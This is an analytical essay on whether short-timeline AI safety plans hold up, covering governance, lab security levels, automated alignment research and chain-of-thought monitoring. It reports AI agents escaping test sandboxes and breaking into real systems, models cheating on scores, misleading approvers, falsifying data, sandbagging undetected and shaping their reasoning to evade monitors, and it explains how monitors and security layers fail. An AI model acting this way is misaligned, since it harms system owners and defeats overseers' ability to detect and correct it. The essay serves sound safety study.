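Hobbhahn's assumption has held up well as a forecast. By late November 2026 there was no major treaty on AI and no American federal law of the kind he ruled out. The European rules don't count against him, since he was writing about the United States and Britain, and the EU had already adopted its law. Aschenbrenner called a safety treaty with China fanciful, and a dialogue inside a trade negotiation is much less than a treaty. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology had some bad elements and needed watching.

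Governments still did more than a reader of the early plans would have expected. Within two years of Hobbhahn's post, Trump was discussing superintelligence by name, the Chinese president may have been too, and a large state had made safety frameworks compulsory. Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress quoted by VOA, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, that argued against handing society over to AI. Her demand would have seemed eccentric in Congress in January 2025, and it may still have few supporters there.

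Even a correct forecast that "no major law will pass" is a reason to ignore legislation only if extra effort would not have changed the outcome. SB 53 passed because people kept working on the subject after the veto, and with more help they might have got a provision on when a company must stop. The assumption also discouraged work that would have been finished by now. If serious engineering on verification had begun when Hobbhahn wrote, two years of it would have given Bessent's delegation something to propose beyond a hotline.

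If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, it is now too late for most of these measures unless a crisis speeds up the usual process. California's law and the EU's powers are already in force, New York's law soon will be, and companies and regulators can use them well or badly. A treaty would need a scare comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 or later, the case for leaving governments out is much weaker than it was when Hobbhahn made his assumption. He could reasonably take for granted a hostile governor in California and no official talks with China, and neither obstacle remains.

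## Whether laboratory security can be ready in time

Companies can improve their security without waiting for a law or a treaty. Aschenbrenner, Hobbhahn and Plan A all treat security as essential. MIRI's draft treaty leaves it out, presumably because the treaty would stop companies from training the models most worth stealing.

Almost none of the other measures in these plans apply to a stolen model, because monitoring and containment cover only the copies that the company runs. A theft may also eliminate the lead that a developer hoped to use for safety work, as it nearly does in "AI 2027".

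Stealing a model also saves the cost of training it. RAND (2024) cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Running hundreds of thousands of copies as AI researchers would still take an enormous number of chips, so a stolen model is worth more to a large state than to a criminal gang.

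### RAND's five levels

The security scale that Hobbhahn uses comes from RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from cracking passwords to bribing staff. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kinds of attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
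|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
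| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the highest level, than about SL4. It says a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers that level is meant to stop, but that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" its attackers. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

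The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the weights being large. Suppose a model takes up five terabytes and the only connection out of the data centre carries one megabyte per second. Copying the model out would take about 58 days, which would give the company time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits would be extremely useful, but others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

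Companies can adopt most of the measures at SL1 and SL2 fairly quickly, since these are largely standard good practice. SL5, the highest level, needs new buildings, hardware and hiring practices. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the measures that take years. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from AI companies, data centres and government.

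Under the draft standard, a company develops its models on a network with no connection to the outside world and keeps the weights in still more isolated "enclaves" inside it. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and large transfers between enclaves must use encrypted physical media. This may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, which companies might want to do when a single site has too little power.

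Chips would also have to protect a model from someone who had taken control of the computer around them or physically opened the hardware, which commercial AI chips do not yet fully do. Manufacturers need years to develop such features, so a company that wants them in 2029 has to influence the design long before then. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

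Algorithmic secrets, Aschenbrenner's more immediate worry, are harder to protect than weights because limiting outgoing data does little to stop an employee from leaking an idea they remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's five levels to this problem. Its main recommendation is compartmentalisation, where each researcher knows only what their work requires and few people know how the whole system fits together.

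These levels are only rough guides. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Is SL4 enough?

Hobbhahn set SL4 as the minimum for when an AI can replace a top researcher, and he doubted that companies could reach SL5 by then. The SL5 Task Force's timetable supports his doubt. The task force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, which would require companies to start the slow work now. A company that had prepared would still need up to six months to switch to SL5.

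SL4 is probably too low for the moment Hobbhahn has in mind. RAND defines it as stopping most standard operations by capable states, and a state that understood what an automated AI researcher could do would likely put more than a standard operation into stealing one. Thiergart and colleagues give a company approaching fully automated AI research as a main example of an organization that needs SL5. They picture an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

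Stopping "most" attempts to steal the weights is a weak guarantee, because one success is enough. A company with a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent attempts would still have about a 40% chance of losing the weights (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Hobbhahn expects government protection, and Aschenbrenner wants a secure government site. Either might close some of the gap between SL4 and SL5, but only if the government gets involved early enough to affect the design of the buildings.

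In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn also proposes a much cheaper measure. Companies would give their security teams each new model about three months before public release, so they could use it to find and fix weaknesses. He suspects the main obstacles are inertia and office politics. The idea is sensible at any security level, but it gives less protection if a model is already dangerous while the company is still testing it.

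### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has published fairly specific security goals, but they don't commit it to SL4. Its existing security standard, ASL-3, aims to protect weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state-sponsored programmes only when they use broad, untargeted techniques, according to the passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). ASL-3 is therefore much closer to SL3 than to SL4.

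Anthropic scored 10% in that outside assessment on whether it had set measurable thresholds for containment. The score is for the company's written policy, so its actual defences could be considerably better or worse.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. In the earlier version, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise in February 2026 but did not lower any of its existing safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

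Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others go on, the least careful ones will set the pace. This partly applies to security, because a thief can steal the model of whichever leading company has the weakest defences. But a company that protects its weights still makes its own model harder to steal, whatever its rivals do. Better security also seems less likely than a pause to make a company fall behind, at least until that security requires isolated networks and much smaller teams.

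The recommendation also seems to expect too much of SL4. Anthropic says that stealing weights should not make even teams backed by the most capable states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. RAND's SL4 doesn't offer that much protection against a state's highest-priority operations.

Anthropic may already be close to the point at which its recommendation applies. One of its tests is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in part because of research automation, and is likely to accelerate further. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is close to that threshold. But METR used its own measure and comparison period, so its estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has met the test.

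Anthropic may not meet its largest security goal until several months after its systems can automate the work of large research teams. As of 19 October 2026, the company thought its systems might plausibly do this as soon as early 2027. It expected to have met most of its goals by then, but its target date for the largest security goal, completing a "strong majority" of the improvements on its main security list, was 1 July 2027.

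Isolated networks, which are central to the SL5 design, look less likely to be ready. In May Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one to two years, when it said powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype to see how much isolation would slow its researchers, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical protection such a system would also need.

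In May the company also postponed work on this prototype from the middle of the month to the end of September, so that the people working on it could help with more immediate security improvements. Hobbhahn thought this kind of triage was necessary, and it was probably right for 2026. But SL5 will never be ready if companies keep making the same choice.

On this evidence, a company that makes security a priority could realistically have much better security by mid-2027. It is uncertain whether it could reach SL4 by then, and SL5 would come after 2027 even on the schedule of the people trying hardest to achieve it.

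Companies must also keep improving their defences to stay at the same security level. In September Anthropic (2026) reported that AI had removed much of the difference in labour and tools between state-backed hackers and individuals. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they stop, so defences that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer do so. Rivals may also be able to copy a model without stealing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported that Anthropic has accused Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Such copying can involve training a new model on an existing model's answers, which securing the weights does not prevent.

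### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR reviewed the incident in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scoring them.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside testing environment had been left connected by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The institute had deliberately given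 the model internet access.

The earliest incident took place in April, and nobody noticed for about three months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

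Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, blames both poor operational security and the models. The company thinks the models may have explained away signs that they were on the real internet. The models were also willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

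Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward a model for cheating, contributed to this behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic doesn't claim it was the only cause.

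These incidents are strong evidence that companies were not ready to contain their most capable agents. In the tests involved, Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence, the correct configuration of the environment. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3 and four at SL4. The failures also happened during tests meant to measure dangerous abilities, when a company should be most alert.

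The incidents involving Anthropic's models are much weaker evidence about theft by states. The models got out of an outside partner's test environment, not the systems that hold Anthropic's weights, and the company said its internal security was "not a contributing factor". Its account describes models entering other people's computers and doesn't mention any model copying itself. A spy who wanted the weights would be trying to get into Anthropic's systems and would face different defences.

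The public record can't show that the weights are safe, though. RAND's experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and that such intruders often go undetected for years. The incidents give some indirect reason for concern, because models that can break into other organisations would also help anyone trying to break into an AI company.

### How the companies responded

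Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and built a monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to run these tests without internet access by default, check the environment before each test and monitor the model as it works. It also moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. These changes are sensible, and the easier ones could have been in place before April.

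ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that OpenAI also promised better security, and that METR had already published its independent review of the OpenAI incident when Anthropic was planning an independent review of its own. Both companies also paused some training, according to Nolan (2026).

Anthropic had begun a larger security effort in April, before it knew about the incidents. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

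That is encouraging for Hobbhahn, since it shows that a company can improve its defences within months once its leaders decide to. But the effort overlooked the outside tests where the incidents occurred, which shows that a company can have strong defences in most places and still miss one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another gap. Filters meant to stop help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models for eleven months, until April 2026.

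### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Stronger security also makes it harder for outsiders to notice such gaps. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed an embarrassing break-in. If OpenAI had kept it secret, Anthropic might have taken longer to discover its own incidents.

The higher levels of protection would restrict much of the contact through which outsiders learn what companies are doing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting algorithmic secrets from capable states could require isolated sites, intensive vetting, and limits on travel, remote work and communication. Outside researchers could no longer easily check a company's safety claims, and auditors who still had access would depend on the company for information.

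Vetting would also exclude many of the people companies want to hire. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that government background checks can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of the best AI researchers originally come from China. Some of those excluded could presumably take their knowledge to a less secure company.

The best reply is that companies can limit strict security to some people and clear selected outsiders for access. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company doesn't require direct access to the full weights. The strictest rules would therefore affect only small groups. An evaluator could question a model through a restricted interface, or examine its internal workings inside a secure building, without being able to take the weights.

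Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access than outside testers usually get. It also plans to publish proposals by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the evaluators' access and protect their independence. METR's recent study inside the company suggests that such access is practical, but Anthropic redacted parts of it, so the public still has to take much of METR's judgement on trust. Evaluators will be less independent if the company chooses them, pays them and can end their access.

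Foreign inspectors pose a harder problem, because SL5 is designed largely to keep out the states they work for. Plan A would admit Chinese auditors and make companies publish their training methods, which would give away many of the secrets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain how to protect, though not the model weights.

Inspectors might be able to do much of their work without seeing anything secret. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built it to detect tampering with its own systems, but a similar tool might help an inspector confirm that a data centre was running an approved model. Under Anthropic's policy, states bound by a credible safety agreement needn't count as threats to one another's weights, so an agreement could make SL5 less necessary. Until there is one, companies have to design their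 next data centres to keep Chinese intelligence out, and those buildings will be much harder to adapt for Chinese inspectors once they are finished.

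## Whether readable reasoning and AI-run alignment research can carry the plans

Good security keeps a model inside the company, but it doesn't show whether the company can trust the model's work. OpenAI's Superalignment team, Aschenbrenner, Hobbhahn and Google DeepMind all expected developers to hand much of their alignment research to AI systems. The team behind the much slower Plan A expects this too. If these systems can't do the research, or do it dishonestly, the other measures in a short-timeline plan only provide a little more time.

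### How the handover is supposed to work

The plans vary in detail, but the basic method is the same:

1. A company trains an AI that does research much faster than people, and keeps its reasoning in words they can read.
2. People and cheaper AI monitors read this reasoning, so that they can stop the AI if it works against the company.
3. The company runs many copies of the AI on alignment research.
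4. People check the results and use them to train and test a more capable model.
5. That model takes over the research, and the cycle repeats.

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn planned only for the first cycle. He says it is plausible that alignment will advance a great deal once a company has a roughly human-level AI that is aligned enough to help. Later cycles matter too, because mistakes can carry over from one model to the next. If the first model is trustworthy, and each new model has a 90% chance of being trustworthy when the one before it was, the chance that every model is trustworthy after three handovers, as in the better ending of "AI 2027", is about 73% (0.9³).

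Relying on AIs to do alignment research also looks circular. A company needs the research because it can't yet tell whether a very capable AI is trustworthy, but it can't rely on the research unless it trusts the AI that did it. A scheming AI could deliver a method that seems to work but leaves the next model loyal to the schemer, as Agent-4 intended. An honest AI with poor judgement could deliver a bad method by mistake.

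Supporters of the handover can answer that checking research is often easier than producing it, so the company needn't trust the AI researcher. They can also say that the first AI researchers may be too weak to deceive the people watching them, or that several AI systems can check one another. Each argument holds for some kinds of research, and the experiments of 2026 give a fair idea of which kinds.

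But checking research would have to be much easier than producing it. If checking took a tenth as long, the same human researchers would need ten years to check the century of research Hobbhahn hopes for. Most of the checking would therefore have to be automated.

### Research that a computer can score

Automatic checking works well when a problem already has a good test. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and revealing private information. The researchers did the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

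Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw the scores before trying again. It could read the other agents' results but could not copy answers from a more capable model.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved, (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score), so raising a model from 40% to 70% scored 0.5. Each fault had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these scores, so a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on just one test. This made it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting a single badly designed test. A further test, which the agents never saw, measured whether the improvement carried over.

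On that hidden test, the agents' top method improved on the original model for all ten faults. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could not rule out smaller losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults, including deception.

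Twenty-eight human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to revise it after seeing a result, while the AI figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues say that it isn't a direct comparison. In a fairer test, they compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they didn't, and found no real difference, so human direction seems to add little on problems like these.

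One experiment came close to a handover. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for so little work, but the early version had already received some alignment training. Opus was also only slightly more capable than Sonnet, scoring 158 to Sonnet's 156 on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. A company that relied on the handover would eventually face much larger gaps in capability.

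These experiments mostly avoid circularity because a test shows whether each method works, which was one reason for choosing them. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers are more dangerous on tasks where people have to judge the answer, because people may miss errors. Such tasks include supervising a system more capable than its supervisor and getting a model to reveal what it knows. A company would need to know how to do both before it could safely build superintelligence.

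The agents could also work only on faults that somebody had already identified and written a test for. A new model may have faults that no earlier model had, and some may show only when an AI works on a task for days. If each attempt took two days instead of half an hour, an agent could make only about a hundredth as many in the same time. Alignment research might then fall behind other AI research even if AI did both, since developers get quicker feedback on whether a model has become more capable.

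Anthropic was aware of this danger. In April, it asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) how alignment could keep up now that models were helping to develop their successors. Anthropic had built agents to study how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one, the problem Aschenbrenner had worked on at OpenAI, and it reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. The result is encouraging, but the agents were again doing work with a score they could try to raise.

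### Research that needs judgement

AI agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then graded the agents' papers.

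One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model meets data unlike its training data. The authors gave the AI papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents could do the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faulty computers and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. Their first ideas also resembled those of the original authors. The agents went wrong when the early results were disappointing.

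The agent studying personas had planned to explore three methods for at least 36 hours, but settled on one after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, mostly on artificial data, and gave up on all of them within its first fourteen hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist. The expert who reviewed its paper called this "a huge leap". An alignment researcher who reasoned this way might run a few weak tests for scheming, find nothing, and conclude that the model wasn't scheming.

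AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, which supports the claim that checking is easier than producing. But the reviewers mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the work. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the agents' reviewer could have recognised a good one.

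Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had faked results to make the papers more convincing. The agents dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them. This is good news about their honesty, but it means that a monitor looking for scheming wouldn't have caught the problem, and the company would have been left with a useless result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the study's core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is close, which they disclose. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do advanced AI research. They repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. More capable models have appeared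 since and might do better on the same test, but it is up to developers to show that they do.

The companies' publications on AI-led research don't settle whether the plans can rely on it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when Anthropic wrote about AI building itself, it cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended tasks, as judged by an AI. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks, but it left this out of the 81-page safety document for the release. METR's November study of Anthropic is stronger evidence, but mainly about work that is easy to check.

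### What the written reasoning still reveals

An AI that has to think in writing can't easily plan a deception without leaving a record. Chen and colleagues relied on this to look for cheating. Their monitors read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had just rerun the same model, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Eight had tried to mislead the system that approved their proposals, and some wrote openly about what they were doing.

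This kind of monitoring may become harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, says that "monitorability", or how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes and does, has decreased since GPT-5.6 Sol. The decrease was substantial when monitors could see only the chain of thought, mostly because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained harder to monitor on some tests.

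OpenAI also measured how well its models could control their own reasoning by giving them questions with instructions about how to write their thoughts, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These instructions were harmless, but if a model can choose how its reasoning looks, people have less reason to believe that reasoning.

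Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. So far OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside ordinary text. If Astra needs to write out its reasoning to do something harmful, a monitor still has a good chance of seeing it. But that protection covers fewer tasks as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

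How reliably monitoring detects misbehaviour depends heavily on the type. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage during ordinary programming work, a sensitive monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught almost all of it, although the company's regular system sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities, it could do so undetected.

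Deliberately poor work is the greater danger for automated alignment research. OpenAI acknowledges that someone who sees only a model's actions may not be able to tell whether it failed at safety research on purpose. Experiments by Kirgis and colleagues show that apparently honest agents often do poor research, so a dishonest agent's deliberate failures could be mistaken for honest ones.

OpenAI's main defence is that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on 54,218 programming tasks from inside the company, OpenAI's monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this difference may be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour, though Astra's actions alone were easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

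Apollo Research found a larger improvement in a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Even at Astra's rate, a company that ran 100,000 similar tasks would get about 170 falsified results. The UK AI Security Institute found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted.

Models increasingly notice that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo found that, at a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Astra's figure was 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo also had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned.

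Hobbhahn wanted companies to avoid designs in which a model reasons in numbers, but that may not be enough. The trade site Forkast blamed the decline in readability on a design called recurrent depth. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain why Astra controls its reasoning so well, and fairly confident that it didn't directly train the model to do so. It found that this ability grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. If OpenAI is right, ordinary training can make written reasoning less reliable even when a company avoids the designs Hobbhahn warned about.

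Unlike OpenBrain in "AI 2027", OpenAI was trying to keep its models' reasoning readable, but it still became less so. Jakub Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers had already put their names to a 2025 paper that called monitoring such reasoning "fragile", as Gizmodo pointed out.

Hobbhahn also asked companies to tell others as soon as possible if training made a model's reasoning unreadable. OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the decline on the day it released Astra. It says it will not let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It has not disclosed the limit, so nobody outside the company can tell how close Astra came to it.

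### AI systems that check one another

If people can't check the research quickly enough, other AI systems will have to help. They can already catch some simple errors. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, agents working under a lead agent made up or misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught all five. But the lead agent had instructions to double-check their work, and there is no sign that the other agents were trying hard to fool it.

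Agents may share blind spots, though. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to do the research, approve the code and review suspected cheating. Their figure of 2.4% is a minimum, because the model might overlook the kinds of cheating it is inclined to do.

The benefit of a second monitor depends on whether it misses the same sabotage as the first. Two monitors that each miss 10% of sabotage will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if they always miss the same cases. Hobbhahn wanted experiments to find out how often different monitors miss the same cases, for example by comparing monitors that read a model's output with probes that examine its internal activity.

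A company could use different models for research and monitoring, but an older model may not understand what a newer one is doing, and models of similar ability might cooperate in ways nobody wants. Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. This is a poor sign for a plan that relies on many agents to monitor one another, though it doesn't show that the agents colluded.

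### How far Hobbhahn's conditions are met

In late 2026, leading models still do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. Hobbhahn also wanted this reasoning to be faithful, but the evidence from Astra suggests that it is only partly faithful and becoming less so.

Monitoring is closer to what he asked for. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with tools, inside the company and for customers, and the internal system can alert staff who can stop a task. New models must also pass an alignment test before employees can use them. Containment is further behind, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

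His central condition was that the first AI to greatly speed up research should not be scheming successfully. Nobody has shown that a current model is doing so, and the falling rates of sabotage and falsified data are reassuring. But the tests can't rule out successful scheming, because the model often suspects it is being tested. The condition will also be harder to meet for an AI that can replace a top researcher, and by then the reasoning that companies can read may be less informative.

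AI can already do the engineering in alignment research and improve a model's score on a known fault. Nobody has shown that it can reliably choose the right question, recognise when the evidence is too weak, or find a fault that no test covers. Nor has anyone shown that an AI can judge whether a more capable successor is safe. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people then refine the best ones. This is a sensible use of present models, and a company could adopt it now.

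But it would not produce Hobbhahn's century of research in a year. If a fifth of the work still needed human judgement, at the usual human speed, research could go at most five times faster, no matter how quickly AI did the rest. To go a hundred times faster, a company could rely on people for no more than 1% of the work.

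## Whether the assumptions fit together

Most of the plans contain at least two premises that are plausible separately but hard to believe together. For example, the company in Hobbhahn's post will wait three months at most, but people will need time for alignment research if it still requires human judgement. The limit is also hard to reconcile with other things he asks of the company. An author can usually remove such a conflict, though doing so means giving something up.

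### Three months, or five times the cost

Hobbhahn acknowledges one of these conflicts in *What's the short timeline plan?*, where he writes that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might also refuse to pay two to five times as much for readable reasoning.

Aschenbrenner's trends give a rough idea of how serious the conflict is. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a company's effective compute grows tenfold a year. A company that needs twice as much effective compute for everything it does with AI will then stay about 3.6 months behind an otherwise identical rival (12 × log₁₀ 2). If it needs five times as much, it will stay about 8.4 months behind. A company that refuses to fall more than three months behind can use only about 1.8 times as much as its rival for the same work (10^0.25).

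The real delay would probably be shorter, because readable reasoning may add little to the cost of some kinds of training. A rich company might also find it easier to buy more chips than to lose time. But Hobbhahn worries most about a company using AI for its own AI research, which is also where a company in a race most wants speed.

If every company accepted the same burden, none would fall behind. Hobbhahn seems to have this in mind when he writes that "we" should "all agree" to treat readable reasoning as important. But companies that could agree on this, and check that the others complied, could also agree to wait longer than three months.

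OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November 2026. It wants developers to adopt common capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. In effect, it is asking for a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should focus on monitoring because models have become harder to monitor, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

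A single company could limit the extra cost to its most dangerous work. If it paid five times as much for a tenth of its AI use, its total cost would rise by 40%, which by the same calculation means a delay of less than two months. But it would have to identify the most dangerous tenth in advance.

A second conflict in Hobbhahn's plan is harder to resolve. A company that discards a model it has caught scheming might need much more than three months to build a replacement. It could keep an older, trusted model in reserve, as OpenBrain in effect does in "AI 2027" when it goes back to Agent-2's original training. But the older model would be less capable, and a company afraid of losing three months may not want to use it.

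### A government that guards but does not govern

Hobbhahn expects the American government and military to protect the AGI project, yet he assumes no major changes in governance. Both could technically be true, since a president could presumably protect a company's data centres through defence contracts without asking Congress for a new law.

The company would give up some of its independence in return for this protection. A government that guards a project will want a say in who works on it and what the model does. Hobbhahn's plan depends on the model working mostly on safety research, while the military may want it to work on weapons or cyber defences. He warns that a war could derail the project by forcing it to put most of its resources into capabilities. The same pressure could arise in peacetime if officials believed that China was close behind.

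Hobbhahn could address his advice to the government too. He would then need a plan for persuading officials to give safety research most of the computing power, and the work on governments that Akash said was missing from Hobbhahn's post would become essential. If he doesn't, the company would have to protect itself, and it probably couldn't keep out the most capable states by 2027.

### Too slow to regulate, fast enough to merge

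In *The Project*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". He doubts it can regulate AI companies quickly enough, yet expects it to combine them into one project within a year or two of seriously considering the idea.

These expectations are compatible if governments can arrange a merger faster than they can regulate. Regulators have to write detailed technical rules and defend them in court, while a merger might begin with a few contracts, a lot of money and the consent of a handful of chief executives. Aschenbrenner points out that AI companies made "voluntary" commitments to the White House in 2023, and he expects them to merge in a similarly "voluntary" way.

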